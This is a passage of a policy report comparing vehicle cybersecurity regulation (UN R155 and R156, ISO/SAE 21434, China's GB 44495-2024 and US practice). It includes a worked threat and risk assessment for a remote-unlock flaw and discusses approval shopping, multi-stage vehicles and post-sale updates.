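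The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped a listed threat, left an identified risk without proportionate protection, failed to secure any space set aside for aftermarket software, or did not test enough. It must also refuse if it hasn't received enough information to judge. After approval, the manufacturer reports on its monitoring at least once a year, and the authority may withdraw the approval if the manufacturer breaks the rules or sample vehicles fail to comply.

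### What an approval proves

Approval under UN R155 is good evidence that a manufacturer has thought about security systematically, but weaker evidence that a particular car is hard to attack. The manufacturer writes its own risk assessments, which require judgement, and if it underrates a risk, the authority's testers are less likely to look there. Testers can go beyond the risks rated high, but they have limited time and know the design far less well than the manufacturer does.

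*Using Cyber Digital Twins for Automated Automotive Cybersecurity Testing (2021)* pointed out that neither UN R155 nor ISO/SAE 21434 specifies test methods in much detail. Two competent technical services could therefore test the same car and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule. The paper proposed software that would generate and run attacks automatically.

Leaving the methods open lets manufacturers adapt their defences as attacks change. If a regulation had prescribed particular defences in 2020, they would have been designed for the attacks known then, and a manufacturer with a better idea would have had to wait for an amendment. Vehicles also differ greatly in their electronics, and a single rule based on risk assessment can cover both a small hatchback and an articulated lorry.

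The open wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a security flaw also breaches the rules. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025), a study of Tesla's mobile connection, matched each weakness it found to a requirement of the UN regulations, such as protecting identity data or withstanding attempts to block communication. Several of the attacks needed special radio equipment close to the car. Whether these weaknesses should have prevented approval depends on whether the protection was "proportionate", which the authority decides from documents the public doesn't see.

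### When UN R155 became compulsory

In the EU, UN R155 has applied to new types of cars, vans, lorries and buses since 6 July 2022. Since 7 July 2024 it has applied to all new vehicles in those classes, including models designed years earlier, as Medam (2026) explains in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*. Each deadline was two years later for vehicles built in small series, so the rule has applied to their existing approvals since 7 July 2026.

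The rule will next extend to motorcycles, mopeds and similar light vehicles, applying to new types from 11 December 2027 and to existing types from 11 June 2029, according to ACEM, the European motorcycle manufacturers' association. Certain mopeds with pedals are exempt, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1455* (2025) explains on grounds of cost. On average, these mopeds make up only 3% of the range of most companies that sell them. The other 97% are ordinary electric bicycles, which come under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Commission thought it disproportionate to make bicycle companies follow a second set of rules for so small a share of their products.

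A manufacturer can get a trailer approved under UN R155, but Medam reads the EU's table of dates as never making this compulsory, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's list of dates also omits trailers. The braking computer in a heavy trailer, which helps stop both the trailer and the vehicle towing it, can therefore go on sale without any compulsory cybersecurity approval.

A country can issue UN R155 approvals without requiring them at home. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency was doing so in 2024, when Porsche kept selling in the UK the petrol models it was withdrawing from the EU, as Autocar's *UK keeps Porsches as EU cyber rules come in* (2024) reported. Japan took the same direction as the EU, and the 2021 paper on automated testing predicted that manufacturers without structured security engineering would soon find it almost impossible to sell there.

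### The American alternative

Under US law, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets every federal safety standard that applies to it, and no authority approves the car before sale. NHTSA can then buy and test cars, investigate complaints and order a recall.

American manufacturers appear to have no binding federal cybersecurity standard to certify their vehicles against. In an undated WardsAuto article, written after the UN adopted its regulation in 2020, the security consultant David Lukić observed that none of the safety and emissions standards they must meet addresses cybersecurity, and no such standard appears to have followed. NHTSA has instead issued guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, first published in 2016 and revised in 2022. It recommends, among other things, separating wireless units from the systems that control the car, restricting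 developers' debugging access, and sharing information about flaws. Some of this is more specific than the main text of UN R155, but manufacturers face no penalty for ignoring it.

NHTSA can still act against a safety-related defect even if no standard covers it, and the Jeep recall shows that it can do so within days. In the same case, a European authority would have had to determine whether the manufacturer's processes or the vehicle's protections met the regulation, then choose among corrective measures.

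However, the recall followed two researchers' work on a car that had already been on sale for more than a year. If nobody had looked, or if criminals had looked first, NHTSA would have had nothing to act on. The defect power also would not cover most leaks like Volkswagen's. And once a car is on the road, fixing it costs more and reaches fewer owners, as the update for Hyundais and Kias showed.

Self-certification makes the manufacturer clearly responsible, since the company can't answer a lawsuit by pointing to a government certificate. It also means new technology doesn't have to wait for an official who understands it. The US could write a cybersecurity standard and still keep both advantages by letting manufacturers certify to it themselves, as they do for brakes.

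Copying UN R155 into such a standard would be difficult, though. By law, federal vehicle safety standards must be practicable and "stated in objective terms", so that a manufacturer can know whether its car complies. Duties to make an "exhaustive" assessment and take "proportionate" measures would be easy to challenge on that ground. A requirement that the car reject a forged unlock command is much closer to meeting the legal test, and China has written requirements of this kind.

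### China's listed tests

China issued GB 44495-2024 in August 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers cars, goods vehicles and any trailer with at least one electronic control unit. IGARR's *China* (2025) reported in November 2025 that the certification regulator had added it to the standards for compulsory vehicle certification, so the vehicles it covers must meet it before they can be sold in China.

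Much of the Standardization Administration of China's *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024) resembles UN R155, which influenced it, according to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity*, a European guide to Chinese standards. The manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system, manage its suppliers' risks, and assess the risks of each vehicle. Inspectors read documents and visit the company. But the standard also sets out what the car must be able to do and how to check that it can.

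In the remote unlocking example at the start of this report, the car must verify that a remote command is genuine and unaltered, refuse commands from anyone without the authority to give them, and keep a log of commands for at least six months. A tester logs in to the app and confirms that an ordinary command works, then sends forged and altered commands to see whether the car obeys them. The tester also sends commands that go beyond what the account is allowed to do.

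The manufacturer supplies a list of the network ports the car needs. The tester scans the car over Wi-Fi, internal Ethernet and the mobile network, and compares the open ports with the list. This test might well have caught the Jeep's flaw, unless FCA had listed the open port as necessary. UN R155 names open ports as a threat, but whether anyone scans for them depends on the manufacturer's assessment and the authority's sample.

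The tester also scans the car's externally connected systems for known vulnerabilities. A car fails if it has a high-risk flaw that an official database published at least six months earlier and the manufacturer hasn't dealt with. This keeps the test current without revising the standard, because new flaws are added to the database. However, attackers can learn of a flaw six months before it counts against a car, and a car with a previously unknown flaw can still pass.

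The standard is also stricter than UN R155 about when two cars count as the same type. Among other things, they must use the same address for the manufacturer's cloud platform, and their central gateways and mobile connection units must have the same model and software version, apart from differences that don't affect security. If only some of these change, the manufacturer may need to repeat only the affected tests.

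Listed tests make two laboratories more likely to reach the same result, and they let a small manufacturer find out what it has to do without hiring consultants to interpret "proportionate". But engineers may design only to pass those tests. An authorised command can still do harm if an attacker has stolen the owner's password, and no scan of a car would have found Volkswagen's exposed cloud data. Partly for this reason, China still requires a risk assessment, and manufacturers must add other measures where the listed ones aren't sufficient. The assessment also determines which listed requirements are relevant to the car, so listed tests don't entirely remove the paperwork problem.

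### Shopping between authorities

Because countries accept each other's approvals, a manufacturer can choose which authority to apply to. It may choose one that is nearby, has a short queue or has the best engineers. It may also choose the least demanding one, which gives an authority a reason to be less demanding if that brings it more work and fees.

UN R155 is meant to prevent this by requiring authorities to show each other their methods. An authority must upload its criteria, including the minimum performance it accepts, to a shared database called DETA at least 14 days before its first approval under those criteria. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment, and a UN working party settles disagreements by agreeing a common interpretation. Each approval also goes into DETA, which held about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities under the various UN regulations, according to a progress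 report summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle regulation documents.

Officials have only two weeks to judge another country's methods, and those with a backlog have little to gain from starting a dispute. The database is also closed to the public, so nobody outside the authorities can compare how often each one refuses applications or how strictly it tests. As a result, it is not known how much manufacturers shop around for cybersecurity approvals.

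A related problem is better documented. UN R155 doesn't clearly require the authority that certifies a manufacturer's CSMS to be the one that approves its vehicles. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which two different authorities had done these jobs, which caused problems for both assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026). When the jobs are split, the authority approving the vehicle relies on an audit it didn't carry out. If it later learns that the manufacturer is ignoring new flaws, it can act against its own vehicle approval, but only the other authority can withdraw the CSMS certificate.

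Germany proposed that the same authority issue both the cybersecurity management system (CSMS) certificate and the vehicle approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *CSMS and SUMS* summarises comments objecting that a CSMS covers a whole company, that some manufacturers deal with several authorities, and that the familiar standards for quality and environmental management have no such rule. In June the manufacturers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, instead proposed letting another authority issue the certificate. The approving authority could demand more information about the CSMS and refuse approval without it, and every authority involved would receive the annual reports.

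By September they were arguing, together with the body and trailer builders' association, that a single-authority rule would mean several approvals of the same management system. GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026) also reports their worry that nobody had settled what would happen if someone challenged a certificate. They wanted authorities to be free to accept each other's certificates by agreement.

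The governments were not persuaded, and the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles adopted the single-authority rule, with changes, at its meeting of 14 to 18 September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). The rule still needs a vote in the parent forum in March 2027, so as of December 2026 it is not in force.

Industry is right that the single-authority rule may duplicate work, since a manufacturer with approvals from three authorities may need three audits of the same processes, and auditors are scarce. But accepting another authority's audit relied on the approving authority knowing what to ask for. UN R155 already let an authority refuse an application for lack of information, and that power had not prevented the German case. The single-authority rule at least ensures that whoever approves the car has seen how the company works. It won't stop manufacturers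 from shopping for a lenient authority, because they can take both applications to the same one. To stop that, governments would need to publish refusal rates or have authorities retest a sample of each other's approved cars.

The episode also shows how slowly the regulation changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Cyber Security* (2025) dates the first draft of the idea to August 2025, more than a year and a half before the vote on a proposal of a few lines. That pace is tolerable for an administrative question, but it would be a serious weakness if UN R155 depended on amendments to keep up with attackers. This is another argument for leaving the choice of defences open.

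### Vehicles built in several stages

An ambulance often starts as a van from a large manufacturer, and a specialist firm then adds the body, medical equipment and radio. Motorhomes, hearses and wheelchair-accessible cars are built in much the same way. UN R155, however, was written with one manufacturer and one vehicle type in mind. The specialist may connect new electronics to the van's internal network without having seen the original risk assessment, and the van's manufacturer may not know what the specialist has connected.

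This became more pressing in July 2026, when the EU's requirement reached existing special-purpose vehicles. The working party has since tried to settle when a conversion needs a new approval. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a conversion needs one unless the converter gives clear evidence that the original approval is still valid. The converter should describe what it has added, what the additions do and how they connect to the original vehicle, and explain why any risk is negligible.

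A companion draft amendment from April, in another GlobalAutoRegs entry on UN R155 (2026), would exempt equipment of negligible cyber risk from further assessment, along with standard domestic or business equipment that connects only for power. A motorhome fridge that only draws power wouldn't trigger a new approval, but one that also reported its temperature through the vehicle's mobile connection presumably would.

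The final guidance text summarised by GlobalAutoRegs applies the single-authority rule separately to each manufacturer, so a Dutch converter can use the Dutch authority for a van approved in Germany. Otherwise, the rule could have left converters worse off by tying them to whichever authority approved the van. These texts were also adopted by the working party in September 2026 and go to the March 2027 session.

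The main difficulty is still that converters lack information about the original van. A firm that builds forty ambulances a year can describe its own wiring, but it can't show that the wiring leaves the van's defences intact without knowing what those defences are. The regulation makes each manufacturer responsible for its contracted suppliers, but the van's maker isn't a supplier that a small converter can pressure. Requiring the original manufacturer to give converters a description of safe connection points would help more than further guidance on evidence.

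### Has UN R155 made cars more secure?

The clearest effect so far is that some cars disappeared from the EU market. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that Porsche was ending EU sales of the petrol Macan, which dated from 2014, and the 718 Boxster and Cayman. Complying would have meant redeveloping their electrical architecture, which Porsche considered too expensive and slow. Carscoops quoted a Porsche spokesperson as saying that the platform "will not be converted".

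Press reports blamed the regulation for the end of nine models. S&P Global Mobility, a market analysis firm, checked with its production forecasters and could confirm five: the three Porsches and Audi's R8 and TT. The rules contributed to the end of Volkswagen's small electric e-Up, according to Automotive News Europe's *Automakers, suppliers race to comply with cybersecurity rules for connected cars* (2023).

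S&P Global Mobility estimated that adapting an existing model could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a very small car with few features. That is a small expense for a model that sells in large numbers and has years left, but a poor investment for one near the end of its life. Porsche preferred to stop selling even though the regulation had an easier route for types approved before July 2024. Under that route, a manufacturer that couldn't have followed a CSMS during development could instead show that it had considered security adequately, and could replace technically infeasible countermeasures with others.

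The withdrawals suggest that UN R155 is more than paperwork, because a company that could have passed on documents alone is unlikely to have given up sales in its home market. They are little evidence of how secure the remaining cars are. The change also left buyers with less choice, and Hogg (2024) suggested that Chinese brands such as BYD might benefit, since newer designs have fewer old electronics to replace. The Drive reported that the limited-edition Cayman GT4 RS and Boxster Spyder RS avoided withdrawal at first because of their low production volume. If they relied on the small-series rules, that exemption lasted only until July 2026.

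A direct test of UN R155 would mount the same attacks on comparable cars designed before and after the regulation. No published study seems to have done this. Counts of reported flaws are a poor substitute because the regulation makes manufacturers look for flaws, and companies that look harder find more. In Basu and Staron's figures, reported flaws in electronic control units rose from 6 in 2021 to 20 in the first nine months of 2024, which could reflect worse software or better searching.

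The closest thing to a repeated test comes from ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, which tries to steal keyless cars by relaying the signal from the owner's key. By January 2019 it had unlocked 230 of 237 models, according to Fortune (2019). *Jaguar Land Rover gets top marks in keyless security* (Hildebrandt, 2024) reported that about 9% of the models tested were reasonably secure in September 2024. *Thieves can pull off keyless car theft in under a minute* (Help Net Security) reported that by 2026 the series covered more than 800 vehicles, of which around 15% were adequately protected.

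These are running totals, so they understate the progress. If seven of the first 237 cars resisted and about 120 of the first 800 did, roughly a fifth of the cars tested since 2019 were secure, compared with 3% before. UN R155 may have contributed, but so may insurers, bad publicity and cheaper chips that measure how far away the key is. Many of the newer cars also went on sale before the regulation applied to them.

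Four out of five is still a high failure rate for an attack that UN R155 effectively covers, since Annex 5 lists both the manipulation of remote keys and interference with short-range wireless systems. The relay test needs only two people and cheap equipment, and its result is easy to see, so an authority could run it on every type of keyless car before approving it. A regulation based on risk assessment can leave most defences unspecified and still require a few tests like this one for attacks that thieves already use.

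## Setting the engineering standard and assessing risk

UN R155 requires a manufacturer to assess the risks to its vehicles but does not specify a method. The industry mostly uses the method in the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434. Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022), in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, called it the leading standard in the field about a year after its publication. Its method, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), rates possible attacks by harm and feasibility. These ratings largely determine which defences the manufacturer builds and which ones the approval authority tests, so a rule-maker who relies on the standard needs to know how much the ratings depend on who makes them.

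### From concept to decommissioning

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of engineers, published the standard *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* in August 2021. It applies to electronic systems whose development or modification began after that date.

A company following the standard first sets security policies and responsibilities. At the concept stage, its engineers choose an "item", the parts that carry out one function of the vehicle, such as braking. They assess the risks to the item and set security goals for it. During development, they turn the goals into specifications and check that the hardware and software meet them. They then confirm on the vehicle that the goals were adequate. Further clauses cover production, incident response and updates, the end of support, and decommissioning. Throughout, the company has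 to watch for new weaknesses and agree with each supplier on who does which security work.

Each activity produces documents. Together, these documents support a "cybersecurity case", a structured argument that the remaining risks are not unreasonable, much like the safety case for automated driving.

The standard does not prescribe specific technologies. Backend servers are outside its scope, although a company may take them into account. It covers one item at a time and does not specify how to divide functions among items. The Jeep attack crossed from the entertainment system to the brakes. A company that assesses each item separately could easily miss such a route unless it also assesses the whole vehicle.

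Following the standard helps a manufacturer get a UN R155 approval but doesn't guarantee one. According to UNECE's interpretation document, which the Italian approval authority adopted as its criteria in 2022, work done under the standard counts as evidence that a CSMS complies. The document maps the standard's clauses to the development, production and post-production phases. An authority can still refuse approval because of what it finds in the car. Following the standard alone also isn't enough because UN R155 requires the manufacturer to consider threats to the backend, which the standard doesn't cover.

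### A worked assessment

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 cars of a model that owners can unlock and start from a phone. The backend checks that whoever sends a command has logged in, but not that the car belongs to that person. A stranger with an ordinary account can therefore unlock and start any of these cars.

The asset is the remote command function, and the property to protect is its integrity, because the car should accept commands only from people its owner has authorised. The damage scenario is that a thief drives the car away. In the attack path, the thief opens an account, works out how the app identifies a car, sends the backend a command for someone else's car, and walks up to it.

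The assessor next rates the impact on road users, who include owners and pedestrians, as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Safety, financial, operational and privacy harm each get a separate rating. For theft, financial harm matters most. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, consider a rating of at least major plausible for attacks that lead to vehicle theft, and the example uses major.

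The standard gives three example approaches to rating feasibility. The most detailed, attack potential, adds up scores for five things the attacker needs. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. To exploit this flaw, an attacker needs about a week, some skill and a laptop, and can reach the backend at any hour. The total is 4, so feasibility is high.

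The assessor then reads the risk value from a matrix. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the standard's example:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Major impact and high feasibility give a risk value of 4 out of 5. The manufacturer can avoid the risk by removing remote start, share it through insurance or contracts, keep it and record why, or reduce it. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more.

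Suppose the manufacturer reduces this risk by changing the car so that it obeys an unlock or start command only if the owner's phone has signed it with a secret key stored on the phone. The backend can pass commands on but can't create them, and an owner can register a new phone only from inside the car with the physical key. The manufacturer should also repair the missing ownership check, but this example leaves it unrepaired to show what the control does when the backend fails.

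The thief now has to get hold of a particular owner's phone and misuse the key stored on it, which takes more time, skill and equipment.

| What the attacker needs | Range of scores | Before the control | After the control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
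| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several bespoke tools) | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | | 4 | 21 |
| Feasibility | | High | Low |
| Risk value | | 4 | 2 |

Under the usual threshold, the manufacturer can stop here and record why it accepts the remaining risk. With this control, the manufacturer's call centre can no longer unlock a car for an owner who has lost both key and phone. The control also does not protect privacy. If the backend lets any logged-in user see where a car is, that is a separate damage scenario and needs its own rating.

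### Where judgement enters

A more optimistic assessor could give the same flaw a lower risk value, even before the control is added. The time score includes the time needed to find the flaw. If nobody has found it yet and the app's connection to the backend is undocumented, this assessor might allow up to six months (17 points) and rate the necessary knowledge as restricted (3). With 3 for expertise, the total is 23, feasibility is low, and the risk value is 2. The unprotected car would then appear as safe as the protected car in the table, so the manufacturer would not build the control.

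The optimistic result depends on a single step in the time rating. If the assessor had allowed one month instead of six, the time score would be 4, the total 10, and the risk value 4 again.

Breier and Hou found the same problem with attacks on hardware. In one example, an electromagnetic pulse makes a control unit skip a check on its own software. They rated the feasibility of this attack as very low for the first person to develop it, high for a follower who owns a similar unit, medium for a workshop employee copying the method, and low for a thief with brief access to the car. With a major impact, the risk value for the same attack on the same part ranged from 1 to 4.

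They propose that assessors should normally rate the follower, because a car can stay on the road for well over a decade and attack methods spread in that time. That seems right, since the difficulty of discovering the Hyundai and Kia method no longer protected anyone once thieves had posted videos of it. A regulator could adopt the proposal as a one-line instruction, which would remove much of the gap between the two assessors here.

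The rating also depends on which approach is used. The simplest of the three considers only where the attacker has to be, so an attack over a network always rates high and one that needs physical access always rates very low. The approach based on CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws, also rates every physical attack very low. Under either approach, physically extracting a key through an open debugging port gets the same rating as extracting one from a tested secure chip.

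Impact ratings also depend on judgment. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the safety rating has to follow ISO 26262, the industry's standard for dangerous malfunctions, but assessors must decide how far to trace the consequences. For example, stolen Hyundais and Kias were involved in fatal crashes, so an assessor who traced the consequences of a theft as far as a crash could rate the impact severe and get a risk value of 5.

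### Do assessors agree?

Nobody appears to have measured how often trained assessors agree on a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) under ISO/SAE 21434, and Breier and Hou leave such a study to future work. They summarise a paper by practitioners, Greiner and colleagues, who reported that the attack-potential approach gives inconsistent results that often don't match reality, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently.

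*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), a study from another field, gives a rough idea of how closely assessors agree. Two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 60% of the controls and came within one level of each other for 96.7%. A one-level difference often matters in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). For a threat with major impact, rating attack feasibility as low instead of medium reduces the risk value from 3 to 2, which is below the common threshold for action.

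The other study, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), found much better agreement. It analysed a payment protocol for AI agents. Eight people rated 25 threats, and pairs of them chose the same severity band about 92% of the time. But the raters had practised on two examples and did not have to identify the threats themselves. A vehicle assessor also has to find the attack paths, and two assessors who find different paths will disagree even before scoring them.

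Outsiders can't check whether risk ratings are repeatable by comparing real assessments. Czekster (2025) notes in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* that organisations seldom share their threat models, mainly for fear of exposing weaknesses to attackers or competitors. But approval authorities can see these models, and under UNECE's interpretation document, manufacturers should demonstrate that their ratings are repeatable. An authority could test this with little effort by having two of a manufacturer's teams independently rate the same ten attack paths.

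### Ten thousand cars or one

Under the standard's example scales, the theft of 10,000 cars gets the same risk value, 4, as the theft of one. This is because the standard defines a damage scenario by its effect on "a road user", and each owner loses one car either way. At a hypothetical $30,000 a car, the possible loss is $300 million for 10,000 cars and $30,000 for one.

The worked example therefore understates the control's benefit. The fall from 4 to 2 reflects only the extra effort for the thief and leaves out the larger improvement, which is that a single flaw no longer opens every car.

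A company may add its own impact categories, including one for fleet-wide harm, but it does not have to. Under UNECE's interpretation, the risk that remains after treatment must be within the manufacturer's own stated tolerance. A manufacturer that expects to bear only a small part of a fleet-wide loss has little reason to add the category or to set a strict tolerance.

Breier and Hou have a better remedy than multiplying the impact by the number of cars. They ask whether a successful attack stays with one unit or extends further, for instance because all units share a key. When the impact is major, a summary of an outside evaluation is enough if the attack stays with one unit. If it extends further, someone must test the actual product, and the assessor may give no credit for its resistance until the results exist. They wrote the rule for physical attacks on hardware. Eight of the ten published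 attacks they examined yielded a widely shared secret or firmware, or defeated a check that other protections depended on. The rule's logic isn't specific to hardware, so a regulator could also apply it to backends, which reach every car by design.

### What a certificate proves

Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they follow ISO/SAE 21434, though neither the standard nor UN R155 requires it. Tensor Auto, a developer of self-driving cars, announced such a certificate in autumn 2026 (Walford, 2026, *Connected Car News*). The testing company Applus+ IDIADA audited Tensor's management system, including its risk assessment, handling of updates and control of suppliers, and found no nonconformities. Tensor still needs UN R155 approval before it can sell cars where the regulation is compulsory.

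A certificate of this kind is good evidence that a company had suitable processes when the auditor visited and that its staff could show records of using them. It doesn't show that the risk ratings were right, that engineers built the controls well, or that any particular car resists attack.

ISO's own guidance on these audits, ISO/PAS 5112, makes the same distinction. According to BSI's *Road vehicles guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*, it covers audits of the management system and the skills auditors need, but gives no guidance on "cybersecurity assessments", the standard's term for judging the security of a product. ISO published ISO/PAS 5112 in 2022 as a "publicly available specification", a kind of provisional standard that lasts three years and can be extended once for another three, so it can run until 2028 at the latest.

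Certificates are most useful for suppliers. Without one, a supplier with ten customers may have to answer ten sets of questions. A certificate can cover the common questions about process, so the manufacturer can spend its time on the component. A rule that accepts certificates should accept them for that purpose and require a separate test of anything that could affect a whole fleet.

### Assurance levels

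ISO/SAE 8475, another companion document, should eventually give more guidance on how thoroughly to check a component. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) explains its two concepts. A cybersecurity assurance level sets how thoroughly and independently engineers must do the security work on a component. Targeted attack feasibility sets how hard the finished component should be to attack. In the worked example, the manufacturer could require a targeted attack feasibility of "low or below" in its contract with the telematics unit supplier, who would then have to achieve that result as well as follow the required procedure.

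Targeted feasibility is closer than assurance levels to what a regulator wants to know, but it has the weaker position in the draft. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) shows that the drafters cut the assurance levels from four to three and put targeted feasibility in an annex that is for information only.

The working group started in November 2022 and aimed to publish in early 2026. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, still lists a draft dated July 2026. In October, Breier and Hou described the document as "under publication". Legislation shouldn't refer to it until a final text exists.

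ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had earlier tried to go further by applying Common Criteria, the scheme under which laboratories evaluate products such as smartcards, to cars. They disagreed about the project's scope and disbanded it, according to Krzeszewski (2024) in *Updates on Activities and Potential Future Developments in ISO/SAE 21434*. Wooderson lists the usual complaints that such evaluations are slow, expensive and hard to extend to the variety of automotive parts. But their results are comparable, and manufacturers that use the same evaluated chip can share the cost.

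### Process rules against outcome tests

UN R155 and ISO/SAE 21434 mostly regulate how a company works. The alternative is to attack the finished product and see what happens.

The best public example is Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest in Tokyo in which researchers win prizes for breaking into products and hand over the flaws so that the makers can fix them. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the January 2026 contest paid $1,047,000 for 76 different zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. The organisers counted 49 in each of the previous two years, paying about $1.3 million in 2024 and about $886,000 in 2025.

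The rise from 49 to 76 doesn't show that products got worse, because the count also depends on which products are on offer, how many teams enter and how much they can win. Some attacks also fail. Childs reported that one team could not break into a Kenwood entertainment unit on the first day in 2026.

Trend Micro's *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems* lists chargers, infotainment systems and automotive operating systems among the contest's targets. UN R155 doesn't cover chargers, and drivers often buy units like the Kenwood separately from the car, so the contest is weak evidence of whether approved cars are secure. It does show that skilled people with time to prepare keep finding serious flaws in products already on sale, and no review of a company's procedures would reveal those flaws.

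Approval testing involves far less effort. The Italian authority's 2022 criteria allow at most three days for the on-site assessment of a vehicle type and two for repeating tests on the vehicle. If a tester finds nothing in two days, that is some evidence that the vehicle has no obvious flaws, but very little evidence that it has no others.

Outcome tests can't replace process rules, because they cover only the version tested and the attacks the tester thought of. A good process also covers later software updates and replacement chips from suppliers. Because the manufacturer's own risk ratings largely guide the authority's tests, authorities should spend part of their testing time on attack paths that the manufacturer rated low. They should also sometimes pay outside researchers to attack an approved car for weeks.

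### A fixed list of required controls

A regulator could avoid most arguments about scoring by specifying the controls that every car must have. In the worked example, a rule like China's, which requires cars to refuse unauthorised commands, would apply whichever assessor the manufacturer employed.

Critics usually object that lists of controls go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Under UNECE's interpretation document, a manufacturer can fail for taking controls from a catalogue without considering how they protect the vehicle. A control may also not work. Breier and Hou cite a cipher whose built-in error check was ineffective against laser attacks because it was designed to detect a change in one bit, and a laser typically changes several neighbouring bits at once.

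These are good reasons to keep the list short and to write each item as a result a tester can check. Past attacks suggest what belongs on it. Breier and Hou recommend that every manufacturer record which secrets its control units share and verify that debugging ports are locked in the cars it sells. Those inexpensive checks alone would have flagged the weakness in four of their ten published attacks. One of the four, from 2016, involved master keys shared across the remote controls of a whole manufacturer group. Anyone who had extracted the keys could clone a driver's remote after intercepting a single signal.

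A sensible first list would require that no account can control a car it isn't authorised to use, that a key taken from one car doesn't open another, that debugging ports are locked before sale, and that keyless entry resists relay attacks. All four requirements address old, well-understood failures, so the list should go out of date slowly. Manufacturers would still need a TARA for everything else, including attacks nobody has tried yet, but they could no longer use a low risk score to avoid any of the four.

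## Keeping vehicles secure after sale

A manufacturer's risk assessment describes a car as its engineers understood it before launch. Afterwards, researchers take the car apart, suppliers stop maintaining old software, and an attack that once needed an expert turns up in a video. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 100,000 cars of one model in each of seven years. A researcher then finds that the telematics unit will install software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, and that an attacker can use it to send commands to the brakes. The manufacturer has these main duties as it repairs the 700,000 cars:

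| Step | UN regulations | US federal law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receipt | Monitor cars on the road for attacks and vulnerabilities (UN R155) | None; NHTSA's voluntary guidance recommends a reporting channel |
| Triage | Rate the risk and decide whether it needs a response (UN R155) | Decide in good faith whether the flaw is a safety defect |
| Fix | Reduce the risk in reasonable time (UN R155) | Repair safety defects free of charge |
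| Approval of the changed software | Check the effect on existing approvals and notify the authority (UN R155 and R156) | None |
| Delivery | Inform the user and install safely (UN R156) | Notify NHTSA within five working days and owners within 60 days after that |
| Proof | Record software versions and the cars that need the update (UN R156) | Send NHTSA quarterly counts of repaired cars |

### Receiving and fixing the flaw

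UNECE's UN R155 requires manufacturers to monitor cars continually, including after first registration. They must be able to detect attacks from the cars' data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy. The regulation doesn't mention reports from outsiders, so a manufacturer could monitor its cars well and still give researchers no contact for reporting vulnerabilities.

The manufacturer then rates the flaw again. The rating changes because an attacker who can copy the researcher's work needs less time and skill. UN R155 requires the manufacturer to fix the flaw within a "reasonable timeframe" only if the manufacturer's own categories call for a response.

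How long a fix takes depends mostly on where the flaw is. In November 2024 the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah told Subaru that they could take over an employee account and use it to locate, unlock and start customers' cars. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day by changing its own systems. Kia took about two months to fix a comparable flaw in its dealer website that year. The telematics flaw would probably take longer to fix than either, because a supplier may have written the code and engineers must test the fix on every version of the hardware. A single legal deadline would be too long for servers or too short for cars, so a regulator that wants deadlines should set a separate one for each.

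The manufacturer's yearly monitoring report must cover new attacks and confirm that its defences still work, and the authority can order improvements. Because the report is yearly, the authority may learn of a security flaw affecting the brakes months after the manufacturer does, unless the manufacturer decides that an earlier report is "relevant". The Cyber Resilience Act has much shorter reporting deadlines, but they do not apply to type-approved cars. The EU's general type-approval law does require manufacturers to notify authorities of a serious risk. Noerr's *New edition of the Vehicle Recall Code*, a law firm's commentary on German recall practice, calls "serious risk" a high threshold. A flaw affecting the brakes would probably meet it, but a leak of drivers' locations probably would not.

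### When an update needs a new approval

UN R156 (UN, 2021) regulates software updates. A manufacturer needs a certified software update management system, the counterpart of the CSMS. Before sending out an update, it must identify the cars that need it and check the update against each car's last known hardware and software. It must also assess whether the update affects any type-approved system, whether it adds or disables any function, and whether the old test results still cover the car.

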